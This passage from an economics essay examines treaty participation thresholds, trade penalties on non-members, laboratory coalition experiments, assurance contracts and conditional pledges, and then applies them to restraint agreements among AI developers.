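This progress also weakens the clause. A state that refuses to ratify is supposed to lose the benefit of other states' restraint, but here it keeps most of that benefit. It still cannot obtain a legally binding ban, which may become more valuable if the voluntary restraint breaks down. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing.

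### Penalties on outsiders

Trade restrictions make staying out less attractive whether or not a party is pivotal. Suppose that in the ten-party linear example, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.4, each member imposes a trade barrier that costs every outsider 0.1 and costs members nothing.

| Members already in | Outsider's payoff without barriers | Outsider's payoff with barriers | Its payoff if it joins |
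|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

With three members, the barriers are too weak to draw outsiders in. With six, the next party is indifferent between joining and staying out, and by convention it joins. The rest then follow, because each new member adds to the penalty for staying out. Treaties of three and ten members are therefore both stable.

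A minimum-participation clause can spare parties from belonging to an agreement too small to be effective. If the agreement and its trade barriers take effect only when seven of ten parties have joined, the other three then gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol was designed this way. Its import bans could not begin until parties with two-thirds of consumption had ratified, so they closed a large part of the market from the start.

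A treaty with a strong enough penalty can work without a participation threshold. If each member's barrier lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.25 instead of 0.1, an outsider facing three members gets 0.45 by staying out and 0.6 by joining. The treaty therefore grows from three members to all ten, and the penalty then applies to no one.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member of a climate club would keep its carbon dioxide price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a duty based on each product's carbon content, which is harder to calculate and penalises a country only for the emissions in its exports.

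Nordhaus tested the club in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little to cut emissions. At the lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to sustain a large club that made substantial cuts, but at $100 even a 10% tariff was not enough.

The reason is that the tariff's cost to an outsider does not rise with the club's carbon price, while the cost of membership does. If the marginal cost of cuts rises in a straight line, increasing the carbon price from $25 to $100 makes a member's total cost sixteen times as high. A club with a fixed tariff must therefore choose between demanding larger cuts and keeping more members.

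Nordhaus's results also depend on outsiders accepting the tariffs without retaliating. Suppose that in the example with barriers of 0.25, each outsider imposes an equal barrier on each member. Three members facing seven outsiders would each lose 1.75 in trade, and their payoff would fall from 0.2 to −1.55, so they would do better to abandon the club. An outsider would now gain by joining only if at least six parties were already members. A large club could still survive, because a party that left a group of ten would face nine barriers and get 1.35 instead of 3.0, but a small club could not grow to that size.

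The proposed remedy was to change international trade law to allow these tariffs and prohibit retaliation. That moves part of the problem into another negotiation, because the countries facing the tariffs would have to accept the new rules or be unable to resist them. Current WTO rules, with some exceptions, bar members from discriminating between one another's goods, so a uniform tariff on all of an outsider's goods is harder to defend than Montreal's bans on the harmful chemicals and products containing them.

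Another objection is that tariffs are unfair. A tariff does much more harm to a small country that depends on exports than to a large one with a big home market, even if the small country has contributed little to the problem. A club could pass the stability tests even if a poor country joined because exclusion would be ruinous and was no better off than if the club had never existed.

The members must also want to impose the penalty. A small tariff can benefit an importing country, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. A complete ban gives up both that gain and the imports. If nine members would lose by excluding a tenth country, that country may doubt that they will.

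Karp and Sakamoto question how strong the case for sanctions is, noting that Nordhaus argued from one of the simplest participation models. If patient countries can sustain a large agreement without sanctions, as they can in Karp and Sakamoto's model, a club that provokes a trade dispute might make matters worse.

### What would have happened with another clause?

In the linear model, a treaty with a threshold attracts exactly as many members as the threshold requires, or none. But the climate treaties kept gaining members after they met their thresholds. Paris had 74 parties when it met its threshold and now has 194. Kyoto had 173 by June 2007, more than two years after it took effect. The later members were not needed to bring the treaties into force, so they must have joined for some other reason, most obviously that joining required little of them. Many of Kyoto's members, for example,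 had no ceiling on their emissions.

Early members' decisions are harder to interpret because governments negotiate the threshold and the obligations together. If they expect reluctance, they can weaken the obligations until many states will join, then set a threshold they are confident of meeting. In that case, Paris would look successful even if its clause had changed nobody's decision. If governments fear being bound while a rival is free, they may insist on a demanding list of required ratifiers, as they did for the test ban. The list then reflects how difficult the problem already was, so it would be wrong to blame the clause for all of the deadlock.

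It is hard to know how these treaties would have fared with different thresholds. With a threshold of 40% instead of 55%, Kyoto could have taken effect without Russia or the United States, since the other industrialised countries had 46.5% of the group's emissions. Russia would have lost its veto, but some of the other countries might not have accepted binding ceilings on those terms. A test ban that needed ratification by any 40 countries would have been in force for years, but it would have bound mainly countries that were never going to test.

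A larger sample does not easily solve the problem. Karp and Sakamoto cite a database of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements, including amendments and protocols. But Rutz found hardly any environmental treaties without a minimum-participation clause to compare with the rest. Such a database also omits agreements that negotiators abandoned before they had a text. Even a detailed history of one success may not reveal a general cause. Karp and Sakamoto draw on Benedick's account of the Montreal negotiations. He described surprising turns and found that chance had shaped some of the important agreements.

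## What happens when people play these games in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule of an agreement and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with real treaties. Their subjects, usually students, play for small sums of money. Each receives an endowment and can keep it or contribute to a common account that pays everyone in the group. If players must contribute all or nothing, this is the linear model, in which contributing costs c and gives every player b.

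### Coalition size

*Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2008) tested the small-coalition prediction on 80 students in groups of ten. In each of 20 rounds, subjects chose whether to join a coalition, and only then learned how many others had joined. The members then voted on whether to contribute, and the majority's decision bound them all. Contributing cost 1, and b was 0.3 in half the sessions and 0.6 in the other half.

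The theory predicts that coalitions shrink from four members to two when the benefit b rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the average coalition grew from 3.5 members to 5.1. Contributions averaged 41% of endowments without the coalition option and 48% with it, an increase of borderline statistical significance. The average coalition across all sessions included only 43% of the players, so some outsiders must also have contributed, which the theory rules out.

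A second experiment, reported in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016), found that coalitions were larger when cooperation brought less relative to its cost, as predicted. It also used groups of ten. With b at 3, a coalition needed three members to be worthwhile at a cost of 7, and six at a cost of about 15. Coalitions that took effect averaged 4.3 members at the low cost and 6.2 at the high cost, but only 62% of attempts succeeded at the high cost, compared with 96% at the low cost.

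The difference may come from what the players knew. McEvoy and Stranlund's subjects joined one at a time and knew how many more members the coalition needed, so they could tell when they were pivotal, while Burger and Kolstad's subjects had to guess. A player who can't tell whether her decision is pivotal may consider only the net cost of contributing, which was 0.7 when b was 0.3 but 0.4 when b was 0.6. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this is a conjecture.

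### Groups that turn down partial agreements

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four decide whether to bind themselves. Each player received 20 points per round and said whether she was willing to commit all of them. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted. If they all agreed, the software contributed their points and split a 2-point fee among them. If anyone voted no, nobody was bound. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds. The return per point contributed was 0.4 for 11 groups and 0.65 for another 11.

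An agreement paid for its members if at least three joined at the lower return, or two at the higher one. Those are also the sizes that the theory predicts. But 83% of the agreements that groups adopted at the lower return, and 68% at the higher one, included all four players. Groups often rejected smaller ones:

| Willing players | Adopted, return of 0.4 | Adopted, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
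| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

If players had adopted an agreement of three, each member would have earned 23.3 points at the lower return and 38.3 at the higher one, instead of 20 if nobody contributed. Willing players put the chance that all four would volunteer above 60% on average, so the large agreements were not accidents of poor coordination either.

The main doubt about minimum-participation clauses is whether the remaining parties would really refuse to go ahead without the last one. In these votes, no clause bound the three willing players, and they could have profited by going ahead. They still refused 77% of the time at the lower return and 63% at the higher.

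At the lower return, the option to form an agreement raised groups' share of the possible gain from 25% to 51%. At the higher return, the share was 70% with the option and 62% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Failed attempts to agree may do some harm. At the higher return, players whose group had just failed to agree contributed an average of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option.

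Larger groups formed agreements much less often. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve, adjusting the returns so that an agreement was always profitable once half the group had joined. Groups of four formed an agreement in 39% of rounds, close to the earlier result at the lower return. Groups of eight formed one in 15% of rounds and groups of twelve in 11%.

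About a fifth of the subjects always voted against agreements that included at least three-quarters of the group but not everyone. That share did not differ significantly with group size, but a larger group is more likely to contain such a person, and under a unanimity rule one is enough to block an agreement. The share of groups with at least one of these voters rose with group size, from 42% to 77% and then to 90%. Agreements that included everyone would have satisfied them, but in groups of twelve all the players volunteered in only 2% of rounds.

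In Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's experiment (*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, 2010), few players joined when members had to do everything that served their joint interest. Detemple and Kosfeld report that, in groups of ten, letting coalitions choose their own minimum contribution did no better than requiring full contributions, even though the theory of modest targets suggests asking for less. Groups often came close to the best possible result when every player had to take part in bargaining over a smallest common denominator, so the obstacle was getting players to take part.

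### Voting on the threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let groups of six players choose the threshold in each of 20 rounds. Players first had 60 seconds to vote for a number from one to six, and could see the others' votes change. The number with the most votes became the threshold. The players then decided one by one whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. If the coalition reached the threshold, the software collected its members' contributions, and otherwise nobody contributed.

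Each player started with 10 and could contribute all of it or nothing. In half the groups, every contribution paid each player 4.5 on average, so the group did best if all six contributed. In the other half, only the first three contributions paid anything, so the group did best with three contributors. Self-interested players should vote for six in the first case and three in the second, and the coalition should then form.

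| | All six needed | Only three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 72% | 49% |
| Coalition formed once adopted | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds with the best coalition | 68% | 23% |
| Rounds with a coalition of any size | 85% | 48% |

The clause worked well when the group needed everyone. In theory, three players would have joined without it, but average contributions were 4.8 out of a possible 6. McEvoy and colleagues report that groups earned 87.5% of the maximum, and they compare this with averages of 60.5% in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment and 22% in Dannenberg and colleagues'. The comparison with Kosfeld and colleagues exaggerates the clause's advantage, because the 87.5% includes the 10 that each player would have kept without any cooperation. Kosfeld and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the possible gain,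 and by that measure McEvoy and colleagues' result is 80%. That is still clearly better than 60.5%, although the two games differ in more than the clause.

Groups that needed only three contributors achieved about a third of the possible gain. With three contributors, a member ended the round with 13.5 and an outsider with 23.5, compared with 10 each if the coalition failed. Once three players had refused, each of the other three was pivotal and would gain 3.5 by joining. Yet after groups adopted a threshold of three, somebody blocked the coalition in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of those rounds, the person who blocked it had voted for that threshold.

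A threshold of six received 27% of the votes, even though half of the contributions would be wasted, and a coalition of all six players formed in 18% of rounds. Members earn 13.5 whether three or six players contribute, so the higher threshold doesn't raise their earnings. It only lowers earnings by 10 for each player who would otherwise have been an outsider.

Results were similar whether all players in a group were identical or half received 5 from each contribution and the other half received 4. This evidence is weaker than the number of rounds suggests, because each version had only three groups. The groups stayed together throughout, so one stubborn player could affect 20 observations.

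### Why do people block coalitions that would pay them?

McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocking to a dislike of earning less than free riders. Like Gerber and colleagues, they assume that a player minds being behind, and they subtract α times the others' average lead from her payoff. Their second term, for being ahead of others, does not matter here. In a coalition of three, the three free riders each earn 10 more than a member, and the other two members earn the same as she does, so the average lead of the five is 6. Joining brings her 3.5 − 6α, so she refuses if α is above about 0.58.

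The model also explains why a player might vote for a threshold of three and then block it. Someone with a high α would like three others to contribute while she stays out, so she votes for the threshold. But if she turns out to be pivotal, she would rather have no coalition than be a member.

The votes for a threshold of six are weaker evidence of such a dislike. In groups with identical players, a threshold of three took effect 45% of the time, so players earned about 13.9 on average when the group adopted it. A threshold of six always took effect, and each player earned 13.5. A self-interested player who expected somebody to block the smaller coalition would have lost little by voting for the larger one.

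Repetition is another possible explanation. Kosfeld and colleagues' groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so three players could reject an agreement now to get the fourth to join later. At the higher return, each of the three would lose 18.3 points once and gain 13.2 in every later round with all four. At the lower return, each would lose 3.3 and gain 8.2. The same reasoning appears in Kováč and Schmidt's model, where patient parties delay signing until everyone takes part. It can explain refusals at the higher return that dislike of free riders alone would explain only if α were about 2.7.

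Rejecting an agreement sometimes led players who had stayed out to join. After a group of four in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment rejected a nearly complete agreement, a player who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45% of the time. In the larger groups the figure was only 28%, and the players who had stayed out seldom all volunteered together. Yet the share of subjects who always rejected nearly complete agreements was not significantly lower in the larger groups. These subjects nearly always voted yes when everyone had volunteered, so their rejections look more like an objection to free riders than a bargaining tactic.

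McEvoy and Stranlund tested the explanation more directly by changing how far ahead outsiders were. They reshuffled the groups after every round, which left little reason to block a coalition for the sake of later rounds. Each combination in the table covers 52 attempts to form a coalition:

| Members needed | Outsider's lead over members | Member's gain from the smallest coalition | Coalitions that took effect |
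|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 87% |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 62% |

More coalitions failed when outsiders had a larger lead over members, even though members also gained slightly more. Differences between the two universities the students came from cannot explain this pattern, because the students facing the larger lead were at Appalachian State when three members were needed and at Massachusetts when six were needed.

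Coalitions of six failed somewhat more often than coalitions of three. This contradicts another prediction, that players who dislike free riders will form the larger coalition more easily because it leaves fewer free riders. McEvoy and Stranlund suggest that larger coalitions are harder to coordinate, but a simpler explanation is that more people have a veto. If pivotal players decide independently, the success rates at the larger lead imply that each refused about 9% of the time when three had to join and 8% when six did.

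The experiments do not separate dislike of an unequal result from anger at the people who caused it. In McEvoy and Stranlund's game, players became outsiders by being the first to refuse, and a pivotal player who blocked the coalition lowered each outsider's payoff by 18 and her own by 3. Choosing the outsiders by lottery would help separate the two motives, because it would weaken anger as a reason to block the coalition but leave dislike of inequality as strong a reason as before.

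### From students to governments and firms

Subjects in a laboratory lose little money when they block an agreement because others would free ride. In McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment, ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a pivotal student who refused to join gave up 20 or 30 cents. Kosfeld and colleagues' subjects rejected three-member agreements less often when the agreements were worth more, which suggests that higher stakes would reduce blocking. But these experiments don't show how a government would act if the loss were a noticeable share of its national income.

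Governments voice similar objections. After the United States withdrew from Kyoto in 2001, Australia's environment minister doubted that the protocol could succeed without it, and Kosfeld and colleagues cite this as an example of their result. But a minister might also say this because the treaty would achieve less, or because domestic industry would lose business to American competitors. Most industrialised countries still ratified Kyoto without the United States, accepting the kind of partial agreement that laboratory groups often rejected. Russia could also bargain for concessions, whereas the laboratory subjects could only join or refuse.

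The software also collected members' contributions, which treaty members must arrange for themselves, so the results concern participation and provide almost no evidence about compliance. Kosfeld and colleagues ran one version in which members could withhold their points but would lose more by doing so. The results were similar, though players learned more slowly. That version still relied on an authority that punished every violation, and no such authority exists for states.

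McEvoy and colleagues' software also enforced the clause. When a coalition missed its threshold, the round ended, and those who had joined could not go ahead without the rest. The 95% success rate for a threshold of six therefore shows how people behave when the threat behind the clause is certain to be carried out. Kosfeld and colleagues' results offer some evidence that people will carry out such a threat without software enforcing it, but this comes only from groups of four that met again a minute or two later.

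Firms have a reason besides fairness to refuse a partial agreement. In the experiments, an outsider's extra earnings took nothing from the members, but a company that restrains itself may lose customers and staff to a competitor that does not. Laboratory blocking rates may therefore understate how often firms would refuse, even if resentment affects business decisions less than it affects games played for cents.

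## When does a promise to act "if others do" work?

A company that fears losing business to unrestrained competitors can promise restraint on the condition that they do the same. If the conditions are strict enough, such promises have the same effect as a minimum-participation clause, because a party that refuses loses the others' restraint. But each party writes its own condition, so the conditions may not be compatible, and even if they are, each party may wait for the others to act first.

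### Assurance contracts

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) begins with a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone works, each resident gets 900, but one who stays at home while the others work gets 950. Residents may therefore stay at home because their work may be wasted or because the others may do it for them. Even people who would never knowingly free ride will stay at home if they expect too few others to work.

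The mayor can remove the fear of wasted work by starting only if enough people volunteer. Economists call this an assurance contract, in which a pledge binds only if enough others pledge too. Residents can still gain by free riding unless the mayor waits for every resident to volunteer, so that a single refusal stops the work.

In Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), people choose how much to pledge. For example, neighbours offer money for a streetlight, and a collector buys it if the offers cover the cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If each offers 0.5, neither gains by offering less, because they would lose the light. But if both offer nothing, neither gains by offering money alone, because they would have to pay 1 for a light they value at 0.6.

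Bagnoli and Lipman rule out that failure by assuming that nobody offers more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake. Each neighbour then knows that the other will offer less than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less can never buy the light. Both therefore offer more than 0.4, and either one can profitably cover the rest. Under this assumption, people buy the light whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs, provided they know how much it is worth to one another. If they don't, each may offer too little in the hope that the others will make up the difference.

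An assurance contract is harder to design when restraint comes in degrees, as it often does. Suppose the neighbours could buy two lights. The first costs 1 and is worth 1 to each of them, and the second costs 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each. Both lights are worth buying, but if the offers add up to the 2.3 needed for both, at least one neighbour is offering more than 1. That neighbour can withhold 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time and stopping as soon as a round falls short.

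### Paying people to pledge

Tabarrok objects that an assurance contract requiring everyone's consent can still fail if people are pessimistic about others consenting. A resident who expects somebody to refuse has no reason to go to the town hall, and others who foresee this will stay home too. With 25 residents, the game has more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

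The remedy is to pay those who pledged if the contract fails. An organiser offers the contract to N people and sets a threshold of K acceptances. If fewer than K accept, the organiser pays each person who accepted a bonus F. If K or more accept, each of them pays a price S and the organiser provides a good worth V to each of the N people. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract because, when K equals N and V is more than S, accepting is better whatever the others do. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the good is worth $100 and the price is $80. If everyone else accepts, a person gains $20 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If anyone else refuses, a person gets the bonus by accepting and nothing by refusing.

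Since everyone accepts, the organiser never pays the bonus, so even a tiny bonus is enough. With a threshold K below N, exactly K people accept and the rest free ride. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas found in a 2017 experiment that these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok, who has since worked with them on laboratory tests, reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work.

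The contract is much weaker when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the good. Tabarrok solved a case with many people, who value the good at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable contract requires half of them to accept and succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to provide. The bonus must also be about as large as the price, and the organiser pays it whenever the contract fails. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

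For restraint among states or large companies, somebody would have to offer a bonus big enough to matter, and the parties would have to trust that person to pay. Tabarrok assumes a court can enforce the contract. The bonus can also attract insincere pledges. In Tabarrok's model, if the price is higher than the good's value, K − 1 people accept and collect the bonus for a project that none of them wants at that price.

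### Matching what others do

A party can also promise to do as much as the others do. MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015), in *Price Carbon—I Will If You Will*, illustrate this with ten players who have $10 each. Every dollar they put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally, so a player gets back 20 cents for each dollar she contributes. If they pledge separately, selfish players pledge nothing. But if a referee makes everyone contribute the amount of the lowest pledge, a player who pledges $10 can't lose money, and ends up with between $10 and $20 depending on what the others pledge. All ten therefore pledge $10 and finish with $20 each.

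MacKay and his co-authors compare this to a speed limit. If all drivers chose their own limits, they would choose the speeds they already wanted to drive at, so enforcement would achieve nothing. Drivers accept a lower limit if it also applies to everyone else.

The lowest-pledge rule works less well when the players differ. If one of the ten got back 5 cents per dollar instead of 20, a common contribution of $1 would bring that player only 50 cents. That player would pledge nothing, and the rule would then reduce everyone else's contribution to nothing. MacKay and his co-authors propose a common minimum price on carbon emissions, set by the vote of a large majority of countries, and payments from rich countries to poor ones. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* describes an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which groups of four unequal players bargained over binding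 contributions. The groups did substantially better when they negotiated a uniform minimum than when they negotiated individual commitments or a more complex common formula.

Instead of contributing equally, a country can promise to match a fixed proportion of another's cuts. Suppose that when either of two countries cuts a unit of pollution, it bears a cost of 1 and each country gains 0.6. Neither will cut alone. If each promises to match the other one for one, a country that cuts one unit gets a total cut of two, which is worth 1.2 to it. In *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020) studied a more general version in which two countries first announce their matching rates and then choose how much to cut unconditionally. They proved that both countries cut more than they would without an agreement and that both are better off.

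Their proof covers only two countries, and they found gaps in an earlier proof for larger groups. The ten-party linear example, with b at 0.4 and c at 1, suggests why the number of parties matters. If parties can restrain themselves by degrees, each gains from doing so if each of the other nine matches at least a sixth of what it does. At a rate just above a sixth, if one party stops matching, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the other nine, and they stop too. But at a rate of a fifth, restraint is still worthwhile for the nine, so the party that stopped matching can free ride. A higher matching rate can therefore bring back the small-coalition problem.

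### Five conditional pledges

Suppose five AI developers are considering restraint. Each developer's restraint is worth 1 to every developer, itself included. By acting, A gives up 2.5, B and C give up 3.5 each, and D and E give up 4.5 each. A does better than with no restraint at all if at least two others also act, because it then receives at least 3. B and C need at least three others, and D and E need all four. Each developer promises to act if and only if at least as many others act as it needs.

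| Developers acting | Others acting, from each one's position | Developers whose condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | A, B, C, D and E |
| 4 | 3 | A, B and C |
| 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0 | None |

All five developers can act together, because everyone's condition is then met, but no smaller group can. For example, four developers cannot, because only three are willing to act with three others. No promise is broken if nobody acts either, and the developers start with nobody acting. Even A, whose condition is the easiest to meet, needs two others to go first. If the five conditions had been zero, one, two, three and four others, one developer would have acted alone and the rest would have followed one by one.

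The developers can solve this by signing a common text whose conditions depend on the others' pledges instead of their actions. Under the text, all the pledges could become binding as soon as they satisfy one another's conditions. A can then sign first without risk, because its pledge binds only when the other four have signed.

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) generalises this idea. Each party states how much it will do for every combination of actions by the others, and a common rule selects the largest set of actions that every statement allows. For the five developers, the rule starts with all of them, removes any whose condition fails, and repeats until every remaining developer's condition holds. If all five pledge, all five stay. But if D withdraws, E's condition fails. B and C then each have only two others, too few to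 meet their conditions, so they drop out and only A remains.

Losing any other pledge also ends the whole arrangement. This discourages free riding, since D would lose 0.5 by withdrawing and A would lose 2.5. But a bankruptcy or a new chief executive at any one developer could also end it. If each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping its pledge for a year, the chance that all five do is 77%. Looser conditions would make the arrangement more likely to survive a departure but would also encourage departures. If restraint cost every developer 2.5 and each promised to act with any two others, the remaining three would keep restraining themselves after two left, but the first developer to leave would get 4 instead of 2.5.

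Heitzig's rule doesn't ensure that parties make useful promises, because having no agreement can be an equilibrium. So can any outcome that leaves no party worse off than it would be without an agreement. Heitzig narrows the possible equilibria by assuming that groups of parties can change their promises together.

In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) instead lets parties revise their promises repeatedly and make two at a time. Suppose two countries each promise to cut emissions by one unit if the other does. If one country replaces its promise with an offer to cut two units in return for two, while the other repeats its old promise, neither condition is met and neither country cuts anything. If the first country can make two promises, it can add the new offer and keep the old one, so both countries still cut one unit. Oechssler proved that parties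 who revise their promises cautiously in this way eventually reach a result that they can't improve on without making somebody worse off.

Similar rules have worked in experiments with groups of up to 15. Oechssler and a colleague also used such a rule to raise more than €60,000 for Ukraine. They asked people to promise X euros if at least X people each promised X euros or more.

All of this assumes that parties can bind themselves. Heitzig and Oechssler suggest that countries could do so through national laws, and both cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. American states that join it pass laws giving their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but these laws take effect only once enough states have joined. But a legislature can repeal such a law. For smaller groups, Oechssler mentions refundable deposits. If D broke its promise while the other developers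 carried on, it would save 4.5 and lose 1, so its deposit would have to be more than 3.5 to deter this.

### How such promises fail

At the 1978 Bonn summit, seven governments agreed on a package of concessions on trade, energy and economic growth. Heitzig shows that a ring of conditional promises could have produced the same package. The United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, and France would cut tariffs if Germany increased growth. Germany's promise would depend on Britain, Britain's on Japan, Japan's on Canada, and Canada's on the United States. Only an American promise on inflation and a Japanese one on the trade surplus would be unconditional. If the governments had announced these promises separately, with no common starting date, everyone in the ring could have waited for someone else to act. Even with a common starting date, one broken promise would probably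 have cancelled every concession except the two unconditional ones.

It also matters whether the condition is that others act or only that they promise to. Suppose one developer will act once a rival has promised to act, but the rival has promised to act only if the first developer does. If the text leaves unclear whether a conditional promise is enough, both can claim to be waiting in good faith.

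Vague terms cause similar trouble. A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals show "comparable" restraint can later decide that their restraint falls short. The rivals know this, so they can't count on the promise. Suppose each of the five developers independently judges its four rivals, and each of the 20 judgements has a 95% chance of being favourable. There is then about a 64% chance that at least one developer finds its condition unmet, even if all five intend to keep their word.

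Climate negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts before Kyoto, according to MacKay and his co-authors, but failed to find a common measure and ended with national commitments that ranged from an 8% decrease to a 10% increase. In *Why Paris Did Not Solve the Climate Dilemma*, Cooper and colleagues argue that stable cooperation requires comparable efforts and reliable monitoring, and that pledges under the Paris Agreement are hard to compare. Even a single number, such as a carbon price, can be misleading, because a country could introduce the agreed price and cut its other fuel taxes by the same amount.

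A precise condition is still of little use if nobody can tell whether a party has met it. Restraint inside a laboratory is harder to observe than a signature on a treaty, and a party can gain by cheating secretly, as in the five-country game. False alarms are dangerous too, because a strict condition allows everyone to abandon restraint when one party appears to have defected. If inspectors had a 2% chance each year of wrongly accusing each of the five developers, and the others acted on every accusation, the arrangement would have only a 36% chance of lasting ten years. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand who decides whether a condition has failed, on what evidence, and how long the accused party has to respond.

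A party may also make a promise because it expects never to have to keep it. Suppose that restraint would cost E 6 instead of 4.5, so that E would lose 1 even if all five acted. If the good publicity from a promise is worth 0.1, E expects to gain from a binding promise if it thinks the chance that the other four will sign is below 10%. If the promise isn't binding, E gains however likely the others are to sign. Molina and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme fails if countries can back out of their matching promises, because the announcements are then "cheap talk" and the countries do what they would have done without an agreement.

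### What is a cheap promise worth?

Game theorists have a reason to doubt non-binding promises even between parties that would both like to cooperate. In an example from Oechssler, two players get 8 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 6. Each player would cooperate if it were sure of the other. But a player that doesn't plan to cooperate would make the same promise, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates. In theory, the other player therefore learns nothing from the promise. In experiments, such talk does help players cooperate, though less when their payoffs differ.

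Conditional promises also seem to do little to win over the public abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, in which only unconditional pledges by a government increased support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. A government that hopes to put pressure on its rivals through their voters may therefore achieve less by promising to act "if others do" than by acting first.

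Still, a conditional promise can reveal a willingness to cooperate that an outright refusal would hide. Tabarrok points out that when a dominant assurance contract fails, the organiser learns who was willing to accept it and could use this to design a better offer. Molina and colleagues argue that conditional promises are also easier to keep than unconditional ones, because others have less opportunity to exploit them. A developer that would never slow down alone may be willing to do so if its rivals do too, and a conditional promise lets it say so.

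Such promises can also take away an excuse. Suppose A, B, C and E have published binding pledges and D has not. D can no longer say that restraint would be pointless because its rivals would race ahead, since its own signature would bind all four. It must object to the terms, admit that it doesn't want the agreement, or bargain over its signature as Russia did over Kyoto. If D does sign, and E made its promise only for the publicity, E must either restrain itself at a loss or break its word in public.

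## Does restraint in AI have the payoffs that keep coalitions small?

The linear model may fit AI less well than it fits pollution, because a single unrestrained developer might cause a catastrophe or take business from rivals that hold back. Either possibility can make more developers willing to sign, but both make secret violations more serious.

### Cost, benefit and competition

The commercial stakes in AI are very large. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But in the linear model, the number of signatories depends only on c/b, the ratio of the cost of restraint to its benefit, and AI may raise both.

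Suppose that restraint costs each of five developers 5% of its value, and that each one's restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy them all by 2 percentage points. Then c/b is 2.5 and three developers sign, however much each is worth. If its own restraint lowered the chance by more than 5 points, each developer would hold back without an agreement. If it lowered the chance by less than 1 point, restraint by all five would cost the developers more than they gained. The developers count only their own losses here, so they could have no reason to sign an agreement that would greatly benefit everyone else.

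A coalition of three also achieves a larger share of the possible gain when there are fewer parties. With c/b at 2.5, that share is 30% among ten parties and 60% among five. In the quadratic version, it rises from 12% among ten parties to 32% among six and 45% among five.

Competition changes these results. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, report that coalitions usually stay small when outsiders gain from other parties' cooperation and usually include everyone when outsiders lose from it. A developer outside an AI agreement faces both less danger and weaker competition when members show restraint, which suggests the agreement will be small. But competition also hurts the members, which makes them more willing to abandon restraint when one of them leaves.

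Take five developers with b at 0.4 and c at 1, and suppose that each outsider takes business worth t from each member:

| Business lost to each outsider, t | Signatories | Each signatory gets | It gets by leaving openly | It gets by cheating unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.8 |

If t is 0.8 and only four of the five developers hold back, each of the four loses 0.2, so they would stop holding back. Each of the five is therefore pivotal, and a full agreement is stable. The same competition also raises the reward for cheating unnoticed from 0.8 to 4.8. Fierce rivals may find it easier to reach an agreement than the theory of environmental treaties suggests, but much harder to trust one another to keep it.

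### When one outsider can cause the catastrophe

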